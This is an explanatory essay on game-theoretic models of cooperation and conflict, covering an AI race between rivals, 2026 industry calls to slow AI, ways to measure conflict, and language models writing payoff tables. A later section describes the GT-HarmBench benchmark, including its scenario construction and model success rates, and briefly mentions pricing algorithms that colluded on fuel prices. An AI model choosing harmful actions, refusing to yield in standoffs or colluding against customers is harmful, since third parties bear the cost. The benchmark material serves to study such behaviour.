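Rivals who all fear an AI catastrophe can be in any of several games, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a moratorium is worth 0 to each of two countries. Building superintelligence safely first is worth 10, the other country doing so is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100 to each. One country is ahead and has a 90 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster. For simplicity, the chance of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do.

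| Chance of disaster | Leader, if both race | Follower, if both race | Either country, racing alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 percent** | −2.8 | −17.2 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| **8 percent** | −0.6 | −15.4 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **5 percent** | 2.6 | −12.6 | 4.5 | One-sided deadlock |

In every row, a country does worst if it restrains itself while the other races. The countries agree on how bad a disaster would be, yet lowering its probability from 10 to 5 percent turns a stag hunt into a one-sided deadlock. In the last row, the leader prefers the race to a moratorium, while the follower would much prefer the moratorium. If the two were equally likely to win, each would expect −5 from a race at the same 5 percent risk, and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

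Research could resolve some of this conflict. If the leader believes the risk is 5 percent and good evidence shows that it is 10, the leader will want the moratorium too. But better evidence doesn't settle how much each country values winning. A leader that valued its own victory at 30 instead of 10 would prefer to race even at a 10 percent risk. Two governments can therefore agree on how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, especially if each expects different people to benefit.

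### What the rivals said in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called on the AI industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling the pace a "warning sign". According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), two of his main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, expressed support. This looks like a stag hunt in which the players have begun to reassure one another.

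But the companies could all favour "slowing down" and still want different agreements. On 30 November Amodei published a second part to the September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He proposed that the law should block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept pace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A company that is ahead on safety research would presumably prefer Amodei's kind of rule, and one that expects to reach the limit on superintelligence soon might not mind having it.

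Amodei also does not want the mutual restraint that Katzke and Futerman have in mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports slowing the race, but not letting China win it. Katzke and Futerman had already cited his call, in an earlier essay, for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia reason to worry. American companies could be in a stag hunt with one another while their government is in something closer to deadlock with China's.

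People who fear the same catastrophe also disagree about how much caution is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", a strategy of setting a responsible example that competitors feel pressure to copy. He points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and he considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate".

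All these statements may be strategic. A company that is ahead can call for a slowdown to protect its lead, and one that is behind can do so to catch up. Each can also hope that new rules will burden its competitors more. Conduct, usually better evidence than words, is hard to interpret here. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data. A company might behave this way because it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but didn't want to be the only one, or because it wanted only to look responsible.

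Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no particular incident had caused it. The lost time makes the delay better evidence of the company's preferences than a speech, but UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover part of that time. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, and WPXI reports that their price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can have many causes. If investors and recruits reward caution, a company may gain from a short delay whatever its competitors do, and the delay is then weak evidence of how it ranks a slowdown by the whole industry.

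According to ETV Bharat, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He may believe that each company already has enough reason to be careful, in which case there is no dilemma to solve. Or he may think that Meta would lose from a rule that locked in the companies' current ranking.

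President Trump said in the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Taken literally, this means he ranks the outcomes as the leader in the last row of the table does. But a president who privately wanted a mutual slowdown might say the same thing to get better terms, or because he didn't believe China would keep its side of a bargain. Axios reported that his government had also just announced, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the subject. Even rivals in deadlock have reason to want such a channel, since neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. Agreeing to talk about accidents doesn't commit either country to building AI more slowly, or show that it wants to.

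## Telling a conflict of interest from a coordination failure

The statements and actions of the AI companies and governments in 2026 fit several games at once, as do South's missile sites and much of the record on climate policy. Some researchers have tried to tell such games apart by calculating how much conflict a payoff table contains. Others have questioned the parties, or offered them something and watched how they responded.

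### Measuring the conflict in a table

Robert Axelrod proposed a measure of conflict of interest in 1967 and developed it in a 1970 book. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, explains how it works. Each party can demand anything from what it would get without an agreement up to the best it could hope for. The measure is the share of all possible pairs of demands that no outcome can satisfy, so it runs from 0 (no conflict) to 1.

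In the first lake table, where the payoffs are tonnes of fish, each town gets 2 without an agreement and could hope for 4. On a graph, the possible pairs of demands fill a square with sides of 2 and an area of 4. If both towns fish lightly, each gets 3. This satisfies every pair in which neither town demands more than 3, and those pairs fill an area of 1. No outcome satisfies the other three quarters of the square, so the conflict is 0.75. In the second lake table, where Lower dislikes limits, Lower already gets 3 without an agreement. No outcome gives Upper more than 2 and Lower at least 3, so the conflict is 1.

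A simpler measure, which the economists Zizzo and Tan call "game harmony", is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. It is 1 if the players' interests coincide and −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is −0.8 for the first lake table, where a quota helps both towns, and −1 for the second, where a quota harms Lower, so it barely separates the two games.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split a game into two parts instead of reducing it to one number. The shared part of each cell is half the sum of the two payoffs, and both players receive it. The opposed part is half the difference, which one player gains and the other loses. Adding the parts gives back the original payoffs. For instance, when Upper fishes heavily and Lower fishes lightly, Upper gets 4 tonnes and Lower gets 1. The shared part is 2.5 each, and the opposed part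 is 1.5 for Upper and −1.5 for Lower.

The next table shows all three measures for four games from earlier sections, treating the payoffs as amounts. The shared parts are listed in the same order as the cells, starting at the top left.

| Game | Axelrod's measure | Correlation | Shared part | What both prefer to the result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lake, in tonnes** | 0.75 | −0.8 | 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 | Both fishing lightly |
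| **Lake, if Lower dislikes limits** | 1 | −1 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Nothing |
| **Caps, in deadlock** | 1 | −0.8 | 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 | Nothing |
| **Lake, agreement A or B** | 0.44 | 0.33 | 3, 1, 1, 3 | Either agreement |

The last column matters most for choosing a remedy, because it shows whether there is a coordination failure. The correlation doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on which outcome the players reach. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock have the same four pairs of payoffs in different cells, so their correlations are identical. The split is more useful, provided we look at which cell each number is in. In tonnes, the shared part is highest when both towns fish lightly, but in the deadlock over caps it is highest when both players keep what they have.

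The dispute over agreements A and B has the least conflict by either of the first two measures, yet it is the one the towns might argue over for ten years. Someone who asks only whether a better outcome exists will miss the towns' conflict over which agreement to adopt.

### What the measures leave out

Researchers designed many of these indexes to predict behaviour, not to choose remedies. People cooperate more in some prisoner's dilemmas than in others. *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, by Stivers, Murphy and colleagues, notes that researchers have developed a variety of indexes from the payoffs. Zizzo and Tan, in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 × 2 games*, find that simple harmony measures can predict average cooperation in two-by-two games. But predicting how often people will cooperate doesn't establish whether they would welcome a rule that made them cooperate.

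Hausken also disputes what Axelrod's measure implies about behaviour. Suppose the stock in the dispute over A and B falls further, so that without an agreement each town lands nothing instead of 1 tonne. Axelrod's measure falls from 0.44 to 0.25, because the towns now have more to gain from either agreement. Hausken thinks the conflict should rise, because each town knows the other has more to lose from a breakdown and so insists harder on its preferred agreement.

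The experimental evidence partly supports Axelrod. Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, found that his measure was a good predictor of how long bargainers took to agree, but not of how often they failed to agree. The result on timing fits Fearon's model of holding out, in which a worse alternative shortens the average delay from ten years to five, using the lake's numbers and a 10 percent discount rate.

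Some indexes also fail outside the game they were built for. *Constructing Conflict Templates* (Steinmann, 2026) gives a version of Axelrod's measure for prisoner's dilemmas, (T − R)(T − S)/(T − P)². The result is again 0.75 for the lake in tonnes. For the deadlock over caps it is 6, although it should not exceed 1. Steinmann left the index out of his analysis because of such results.

The split has a different weakness in that it depends on comparing one player's units with the other's. Doubling all of Lower's payoffs in the second lake table doesn't change how Lower ranks the outcomes. But it changes the shared part from 2.5 in every cell to 3.5, 4.5, 3 and 4, which makes it look as if the towns have a common interest. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by assuming that the players can pay each other in something like money and that a unit of it is worth the same to both.

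If the towns can give each other fish, the split can reveal a deal that a modeler would miss by asking only whether Lower should accept a quota. Suppose again that Lower dislikes fishing lightly as much as losing 1.5 tonnes. The shared part is 2.25 if both towns fish lightly and 2 if both fish heavily. It is highest, at 2.5, if Upper fishes lightly and Lower fishes heavily. Lower would then land 4 tonnes and could give 1.5 of them to Upper, which doesn't mind limits, in return for fishing lightly. Each town would end up with 2.5 instead of the 2 it gets now.

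Kalai and Kalai also use the opposed part to decide how much each player should receive. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, a short version of their work, has an example in which the best joint result gives 600 to one player and 80 to the other. The rule starts from an equal split of 340 each, then moves 100 from the second player's share to the first's, because the first player could secure an advantage of 100 in the opposed part. The recommended shares are therefore 440 and 240, so the first player pays the second 160. Because the rule rewards a player for being able to outdo the other, a stronger party will find it more reasonable than a weaker one will.

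None of these calculations can correct a wrong input, such as tonnes entered as the payoffs of a town that dislikes limits.

### Asking people which game they are in

A mediator can ask each party to rank the outcomes. The key comparison is between both cooperating and both defecting, since the parties' behaviour doesn't show which of the two each party prefers.

In studies that Halevy, Chou and Murnighan published in 2012, people described a conflict by filling in an empty payoff table. There are 576 ways to do this without ties (24 rankings for one player times 24 for the other). According to a 2013 Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with Halevy, at least 70 percent of people used one of four games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Chicken, and a game in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does, like Skyrms's Prisoner's Delight. People used the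 same games to describe real disputes, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

In all four games, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so most people who sketched a conflict drew one in which both sides would gain if both cooperated. Halevy attributes this pattern to strong assumptions that people make about conflict, though it may be that most conflicts are like that. Modelers may well make the same assumptions.

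Steinmann repeated the exercise with 268 people, who each invented a situation in which two parties had two options. Only 12.7 percent produced one of the four games exactly, though random answers would have produced one less than 1 percent of the time. Many had given two outcomes the same payoff, against the instructions. When Steinmann sorted the games by their equilibria and by which option was best for each player, 50.7 percent matched one of the four.

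This looser sorting hides distinctions that matter here. A game counts as a stag hunt if it has two equilibria in which the players make the same choice, so the battle of the sexes would be included. One of the examples Steinmann gave participants was two friends choosing between two cafés. A game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if defecting is always best for both players, which is also true of deadlock. The 87 "stag hunts" and 10 "prisoner's dilemmas" in his results could therefore include disputes that need quite different remedies.

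His experiment does show that the form of the question affects the answer. Some participants entered numbers in a table, while others described the four outcomes in words and then ranked them. The tables produced more competitive games. When people considered one party at a time, the average correlation between the two parties' payoffs was 0.13 or 0.33 in the table groups, depending on whose payoffs they entered first, and 0.51 or 0.43 in the verbal groups. People who filled in both parties' payoffs together were also more likely to make the game symmetric (50.5 percent, against 37.1 percent for everyone else). A mediator should try both formats and ask each town only about its own ranking, though the experiment doesn't prove that words are more accurate than numbers.

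A questionnaire can also omit the comparison needed to tell two games apart. *Mental Models at Work* (Halevy, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) measured how people think about conflict with two questions: is the best outcome for you that both sides cooperate or that only you compete, and is the worst that both compete or that only you cooperate? Of 413 American adults, 84 percent said that mutual cooperation was best, and 47 percent said that mutual competition was worst. But players in a prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock would give identical answers, because they differ only in whether they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual competition.

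Even a complete questionnaire depends on honest answers. Lower might exaggerate its dislike of limits to get compensation, or hide it to look cooperative. Kalai and Kalai restrict their arbitration scheme to private information that everyone can check later, such as a weather forecast. They exclude private tastes, such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art, and Lower's dislike of limits is such a taste.

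### Offering assurance and a vote

It is harder to answer an offer dishonestly than a question, because a false answer to an offer can leave the respondent worse off. Suppose Upper hands half its boats to a neutral harbour master for one season, so Lower can be certain that Upper will fish lightly. Later, both towns vote on a quota that would bind them equally. If the fishery lasted only one season, Lower's response would depend on which game it was playing, as follows.

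| Lower's game | If Upper is certain to fish lightly | In a vote on the quota |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | Fishes lightly | For |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Fishes heavily | For |
| **One-sided deadlock** | Fishes heavily | Against |

A mediator needs both the assurance and the vote. The assurance distinguishes the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma and the deadlock, and the vote distinguishes the deadlock from the other two games. The assurance also carries a risk for Upper, which lands 1 tonne that season instead of 2 if Lower goes on fishing heavily.

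When there will be more seasons, a player in a prisoner's dilemma may also answer restraint with restraint to keep it going, so the assurance is worse at separating a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Restraint by Lower is still good evidence against deadlock, since a town that prefers both towns fishing heavily has no reason to prolong a truce unless it wants something else from Upper. If Lower does not respond with restraint, the result is harder to interpret, because Lower may distrust the harbour master, or it may keep fishing heavily in the hope that Upper will pay it for restraint it would have shown anyway.

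Experiments on public goods show how people choose when they do share an interest in enforcement. In one that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, 84 people played 30 rounds, in each of which they could keep their tokens or contribute them to a project that benefited everyone in their group. The group did best if everyone contributed all their tokens, but each individual did best by keeping them. Before each round, every player chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens to punish or reward each other. For each token spent on punishment, the target lost three.

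At first, only about a third of the players chose the group with sanctions. By the end, more than nine in ten had chosen it, and they were contributing nearly everything. People can initially reject enforcement that they later prefer, perhaps because they expect to suffer from it or haven't yet seen what happens without it. If the towns reject the quota in one vote, that is therefore weak evidence of deadlock. They could try the quota for three seasons, guarantee that it will then lapse, and vote again.

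In a 2009 experiment, Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote on whom their members could punish. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of people who contributed less than average, and none allowed it for those who contributed more. So people can agree on fairly precise rules for enforcement. But in both studies the experimenters paid everyone in money and set the payoffs so that every player would earn more if all contributed. No player was like Cora, the astronomer who wanted her lane dark. The results show that people who share an interest in enforcement often learn to support it, but not that people outside the laboratory share that interest.

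The quota put to the vote must bind both towns, because each would happily vote to restrict the other. It must also state how much each town may catch, because Lower might support limits in general but vote against agreement A in the hope of getting B. A mediator should look at who voted against a proposal as well as whether it passed, since street lights would win on Cora's lane by two votes to one.

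### Offering compensation

If Lower votes against the quota, Upper can offer to pay for its consent. If Lower freely accepts, that shows it is better off with the quota and the payment than with neither. Lower may refuse because the payment is too small, it is bluffing to get more, it doesn't expect to receive the money, or it finds the offer insulting. This test can make a dispute worse, since the moral absolutists surveyed by Ginges and colleagues became angrier when a compromise came with a payment.

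In 1964 the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to discourage bluffing. Suppose Lower needs at least half a tonne a year to accept the quota. It writes down the smallest payment it would accept, and then someone draws a random amount between 0 and 1 tonne. If the amount drawn is at least Lower's figure, the quota goes ahead and Upper pays that amount; otherwise nothing changes.

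Exaggerating can only hurt Lower here, because the draw sets the payment and writing a higher number can't raise it. If Lower writes 0.8 and the draw is 0.7, it loses a deal that would have left it 0.2 tonnes better off. Understating is also a mistake. If Lower writes 0.2 and the draw is 0.3, it has to accept a quota that leaves it 0.2 tonnes worse off. A town in a prisoner's dilemma would write 0, because it wants the quota even without a payment.

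The method works only if both towns treat the draw as final. If Lower expects Upper to return with a better offer, it still has reason to bluff. Upper must also be willing to hand over as much as a tonne, its entire gain from the quota. Most mayors would also be reluctant to tell voters that they had settled a fishing dispute by lottery.

### Wicksell's unanimity test

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell combined voting with compensation in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes that would pay for it. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost must leave everyone better off, and members should be able to find it and approve it unanimously. If every division fails, the project probably isn't worth its cost. In practice, Wicksell would accept approximate unanimity.

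On the dark lane, the $20 tax on each resident would fail because Cora would vote against it. Charging Ann and Ben $50 each and paying Cora $40 would leave her no better off, so Ann or Ben would have to pay her another dollar. All three would then have reason to vote for the plan, so the test has replaced a claim that the lights are good for everyone with a specific arrangement that benefits all three.

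Wicksell's rule requires the winners to compensate the losers, rather than asking only whether they could. It also protects people whose objections no official can measure. But Klosko's objection to unanimous contracts applies too. Any voter can hold out for a larger payment, so a failed vote doesn't prove that a project would harm anyone. Even a small cost of organising payments may defeat a project that would benefit thousands of people slightly.

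A unanimous vote for an agreement doesn't show that it is the fair choice. Both towns would approve either agreement A or agreement B if the only alternative were no agreement. The small country outside the trading bloc would also vote to join once the bloc existed. Wicksell recognised that his test took the starting point as given, and wrote that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property.

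### Disagreements about facts

So far, both towns have known how much fish each choice would yield. In many disputes, the parties also disagree about what each choice would yield. *Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks* (Rosenschein and Davies, 2017) sorts joint decisions by whether people's beliefs, preferences, or both conflict.

| | Preferences mostly agree | Preferences conflict |
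|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs mostly agree** | Coordination | Negotiation |
| **Beliefs conflict** | Argumentation | Deliberation |

Better information can resolve a conflict caused by different beliefs, but not one that remains when everybody knows the facts. Suppose Lower cares only about its catch, which is 2 tonnes a year without a quota. Biologists say a quota would raise this to 3, but Lower fears they are wrong and it would get only 1.5. It should support the quota if it thinks the biologists have more than a one in three chance of being right. If it puts the chance at one in four, it expects 1.875 tonnes with the quota and votes against. If a survey moved its estimate to one half, its expected catch would rise to 2.25 tonnes and it would vote for the quota.

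Now suppose Lower also dislikes limits as much as it would dislike losing 1.5 tonnes. Even if it were certain that the biologists were right, the quota would be worth only 1.5 to it, less than the 2 it has now, so no survey would change its vote. Yet Lower's mayor might dispute the biologists' figures at every meeting, because "the science is uncertain" is easier to defend to outsiders than "we don't like being told what to do".

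Rosenschein and Davies point out that people who disagree about both facts and goals often can't tell which disagreement is causing the conflict, and may have reason to misrepresent either. A mediator can ask Lower what it would want if the biologists were right. More research is worth paying for if Lower would then support the quota, but if it would still refuse, the towns need to bargain.

Even a pure conflict of belief can be hard to settle by argument. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two people who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each argument rules out some combination of beliefs, and anyone who holds that combination has to change at least one of them. A debater's payoff is the number of true beliefs they end with, multiplied by how much they value the truth, minus the number of times they changed a belief.

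Handfield and colleagues find that debate can produce both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Both debaters might do better if each argued in ways that brought out the truth quickly, but each is tempted to argue in ways that protect existing beliefs. Making the debaters care more about truth sometimes leads to equilibria in which they find less of it. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from measuring real debates. But it means two towns with the same goals could hold many meetings about fish stocks and learn little.

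Rosenschein and Davies mention "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to resolve a factual dispute. The towns could choose the surveyors jointly and write down in advance which results would make each of them support the quota. This would make it harder for either town to dismiss the survey. It would also help to identify what kind of conflict they have, since a town that trusts the surveyors but can't name any result that would change its vote is probably not objecting to the biology.

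## Payoff tables written by AI systems

The towns on the lake can show what they want by voting, answering a mediator's questions or turning down an offer. An AI system may have only a written description of their dispute, and must work out the players, options and payoffs from it. Researchers have already used language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) to write payoff tables. The people who test and train AI systems also choose payoffs, sometimes without noticing that they are taking a position on what the parties want.

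### From a description to a game

In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn each of 110 short descriptions of situations into a program that lists the players, their moves and their payoffs. A logic solver can then work out, for example, which moves would earn a player a given payoff. The prompt included one worked example, a prisoner's dilemma.

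The descriptions covered five games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes, Hawk-Dove (another name for Chicken) and Matching Pennies. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are exactly opposed. Ten descriptions told the traditional stories, such as the one about the prisoners. The other hundred described new situations from business, politics, warfare and social life. Half of the descriptions stated the payoffs as numbers, and in the other half GPT-4o had to infer them.

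On the first attempt, 98 percent of the programs had no syntax errors. The researchers then checked by hand whether each program described the same game as the text, and 88 percent did. GPT-4o got all the traditional stories right, 90 percent of the new situations with numbers and 83 percent of those without. (The paper's own example of a prisoner's dilemma gives both players 5 for mutual defection, where it presumably means −5. A program with this typo would run perfectly well, but it would describe a game in which both players like mutual defection best.)

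This test could not show whether a real dispute fits any of the five games. The team wrote one new situation for each game and GPT-4o used it as a template for the rest, so every description had an intended game before anyone translated it. The researchers also excluded five of the hundred new descriptions from the accuracy figures as incomplete or ambiguous. That is reasonable in a test of translation, but accounts of real disputes often have the same problems. A newspaper report about the lake might describe every boat and catch without mentioning whether Lower would rather have limits or be left alone.

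The same researchers later made the translation step part of a system for simulating games (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024, *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios*). They tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an improved set of 110 descriptions, and each model translated every description five times. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

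| Game | Claude, numbers given | GPT-4o, numbers given | Claude, numbers inferred | GPT-4o, numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battle of the sexes** | 89 | 80 | 82 | 93 |
| **Chicken** | 96 | 89 | 78 | 68 |
| **Matching Pennies** | 69 | 91 | 34 | 30 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 89 | 86 | 64 | 74 |
| **Stag hunt** | 87 | 84 | 83 | 76 |

When a description contained no numbers, Mensfelt and colleagues counted a translation as correct if its payoffs met the conditions for the intended game. A translation whose payoffs fit a different game was therefore marked wrong, even if the description allowed that game too.

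Both models did worst on Matching Pennies when they weren't given numbers. This is only weak evidence that the models tend to overlook conflict, even though Matching Pennies is the only one of the five games in which the players share no interest. The researchers suggest that some descriptions named the winner without adding that the other player lost, and they don't report what the incorrect tables looked like. Claude also did relatively badly on this game when it had the numbers. But if the researchers' explanation is right, the models went wrong where the text gave one player's result and left the reader to infer the other's.

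Both models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) have also worked on translating text into games played over several moves. As models get better at writing the table for a given game, it matters more who decides which game to ask for.

### How GT-HarmBench turned risks into games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model for that decision. It tests whether AI systems choose harmful actions when the result also depends on someone else's choice. The benchmark (a standard set of test questions) had 2,009 scenarios when first published in February 2026, and a revised version has 1,535. It is based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI.

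OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 first read each entry in the catalogue and decided whether the risk involved several parties responding to one another. If so, it marked which of six games might fit: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes, a pure coordination game, and "No Conflict", in which the same option is best for both players whatever happens. Its instructions were to "be generous about game fit". It then wrote a story and numerical payoffs for each pairing of a risk with a game. Finally, it graded the stories for realism and for how clearly they matched the intended game, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

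GPT-5.1 classed 604 risks as strategic and matched each to an average of about three games that could plausibly model it. Judging by the number of stories it wrote, it matched about five in six of these risks to the prisoner's dilemma and about one in four to the battle of the sexes. Using several games per risk gives the benchmark variety, but it also means that a typical risk was compatible with three payoff tables, which may call for different remedies.

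The benchmark's six games did not include deadlock. In each of the six, both players can gain by avoiding some worse outcome, so a risk where the parties had nothing to gain from an agreement would either enter the benchmark as one of these games or drop out. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that the omitted games were strategically equivalent to the six they used. The revised version corrects this and names deadlock as an omitted game that has no cooperation dilemma to solve.

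GPT-5.1 also had instructions to distinguish strategic interactions from "value judgments", technical faults and failures by a single party. Leaving out a value disagreement is better than forcing it into a stag hunt. But many disputes involve both strategy and values, and a yes-or-no filter can't keep both.

Every scenario is also symmetric, meaning that each player ranks the outcomes as the other would in its place. Cobben and colleagues chose this so that differences in power or information would not obscure the basic problem. They think a regulator and a company, for example, face the same underlying dilemma as two equal players. They acknowledge that their design leaves out some situations, but expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas. Whether they do depends on how the players differ. In Holzinger's clean-air example, the dilemma disappeared when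 one state valued clean air more than the other did.

### Who checked the payoffs

Two people each read 30 of the stories, without the payoffs, and sorted them into the six games. They agreed on 26. This suggests that the stories convey their games fairly clearly, though the sample was small and the six games did not include deadlock.

In one scenario, a defence minister is deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. According to the story, if both speed up, they will end up "clearly worse off than if we had both limited". An annotator who reads this will correctly recognise a prisoner's dilemma, but this check can't establish whether real rivals rank the outcomes this way, which Schweller and Jervis's other critics disputed. A real minister's briefing papers would seldom settle that question in a sentence.

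The researchers also wrote a program to check whether the payoffs were in the right order for each game, and 99.7 percent of the scenarios passed. They then tested how much their results depended on the exact numbers, by replacing each scenario's payoffs a thousand times with others in the same order. The best outcome never changed in five of the six games, and the ranking of the AI models hardly moved. (In Chicken, the best outcome changed in two thirds of the draws, mostly because two outcomes had been tied.)

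This answers the reasonable objection that GPT-5.1 made up the numbers, but it doesn't address misframing, which is a mistake about the order of the payoffs. To test whether the results depend on that order, the researchers would have to swap one player's payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, then check whether the story was still a plausible account of the same risk.

### What counts as the good outcome

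In the main results, an AI model succeeds if the two players' choices produce the highest possible total payoff. The model advises each player without access to its advice to the other.

Suppose the minister and his rival have the payoffs from the first cap table, with limiting in place of giving. The payoffs total 6 if both limit, 5 if only one does and 4 if both speed up, so the model should recommend limits. If both governments have the deadlock ranking instead, the total is 4 if both limit and 6 if both speed up, so the same advice would count as a failure. If only the rival has that ranking, every outcome totals 5 and the model can't give a wrong answer. The score therefore measures the quality of the advice only if the story has the rankings right.

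The sum also doesn't show how the total is divided. In the dispute over agreements A and B, both give the towns 6 tonnes in total, so a model would succeed by choosing either one for both towns. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can coordinate with itself, but it doesn't test whether the model can settle a dispute over shares. Cobben and colleagues list the battle of the sexes among games with "aligned incentives", though they note that the players prefer different options.

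A payoff table leaves out the effects on anyone who isn't a player. Two petrol companies that would both profit from high prices, but are each tempted to undercut the other, are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both keep prices high, their combined payoff is largest, but their customers pay more. The paper mentions algorithms that colluded on fuel prices in Germany as an early example of the dangers it discusses. Including the customers as players would avoid this omission, but a two-player table has no room for them.

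The next table gives success rates from the first version, in percent, for all fifteen models together and for three of them.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 44 | 93 | 59 | 2 |
| **Chicken** | 80 | 93 | 91 | 57 |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 48 | 65 | 36 | 48 |
| **Stag hunt** | 58 | 64 | 25 | 17 |
| **Coordination** | 87 | 93 | 86 | 91 |
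| **No Conflict** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **All scenarios** | 62 | 85 | 62 | 35 |

The revised version reports similar figures, at 61 percent overall, 77 percent in Chicken, and 47 percent in both the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players who each tossed a coin would match half the time, so on average the models did no better than chance. Newer models may do better.

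The researchers also added a sentence or two to the scenarios to introduce a remedy, such as a binding contract, a penalty, a side payment or a trusted mediator. Averaged over six models, every remedy raised the success rate, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (a mediator). But in Chicken, the worst outcome, in which neither side backs down, rose from 6 percent of cases to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with an exchange of messages. Models that learned the other side would give way often refused to give way themselves. So a remedy that helps on average can be dangerous in a particular game, even when the payoffs are correct.

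When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to stories about the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the models' success fell by an average of 10.6 points. Models that saw only the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma scenarios defected in about nine of ten choices. People in the naming experiments cooperated less when they heard "Wall Street", and a payoff table may have a similar effect on some language models.

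GT-HarmBench has to stipulate the payoffs because it tests what models do in a known game. Problems could arise if people use the results for something else. A reader might mistake 61 percent for the share of real AI risks in which models give good advice. A developer might also train a model to score well, an approach Cobben and colleagues leave for future work. If every training story offered a shared gain, the model might learn to look for one in every dispute, although nobody has shown this for GT-HarmBench.

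### Agents that disagree about fairness

Researchers who train AI agents to cooperate have made similar choices for years. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual test environments have a single cooperative outcome that all the agents can accept. Many real situations are more like the dispute over agreements A and B, where the parties can fail to cooperate even though all of them are willing.

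If two concertgoers prefer different composers and their payoffs mirror each other, they can settle the choice with a coin toss, which is fair by any impartial standard. The next table is asymmetric and lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed a third standard, the product of the players' gains, which is highest for a coin toss. The toss is worth an average of 3 to Row and 1.5 to Column, for a product of 4.5, whereas the product for either composer is 4. All three standards treat the players impartially. If one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to help the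 worse-off player, both have acted reasonably, but their agents will go to different concerts and get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They tested it in four environments, two of which were ordinary dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. The cooperative solution is for each player to take only coins of their own colour.

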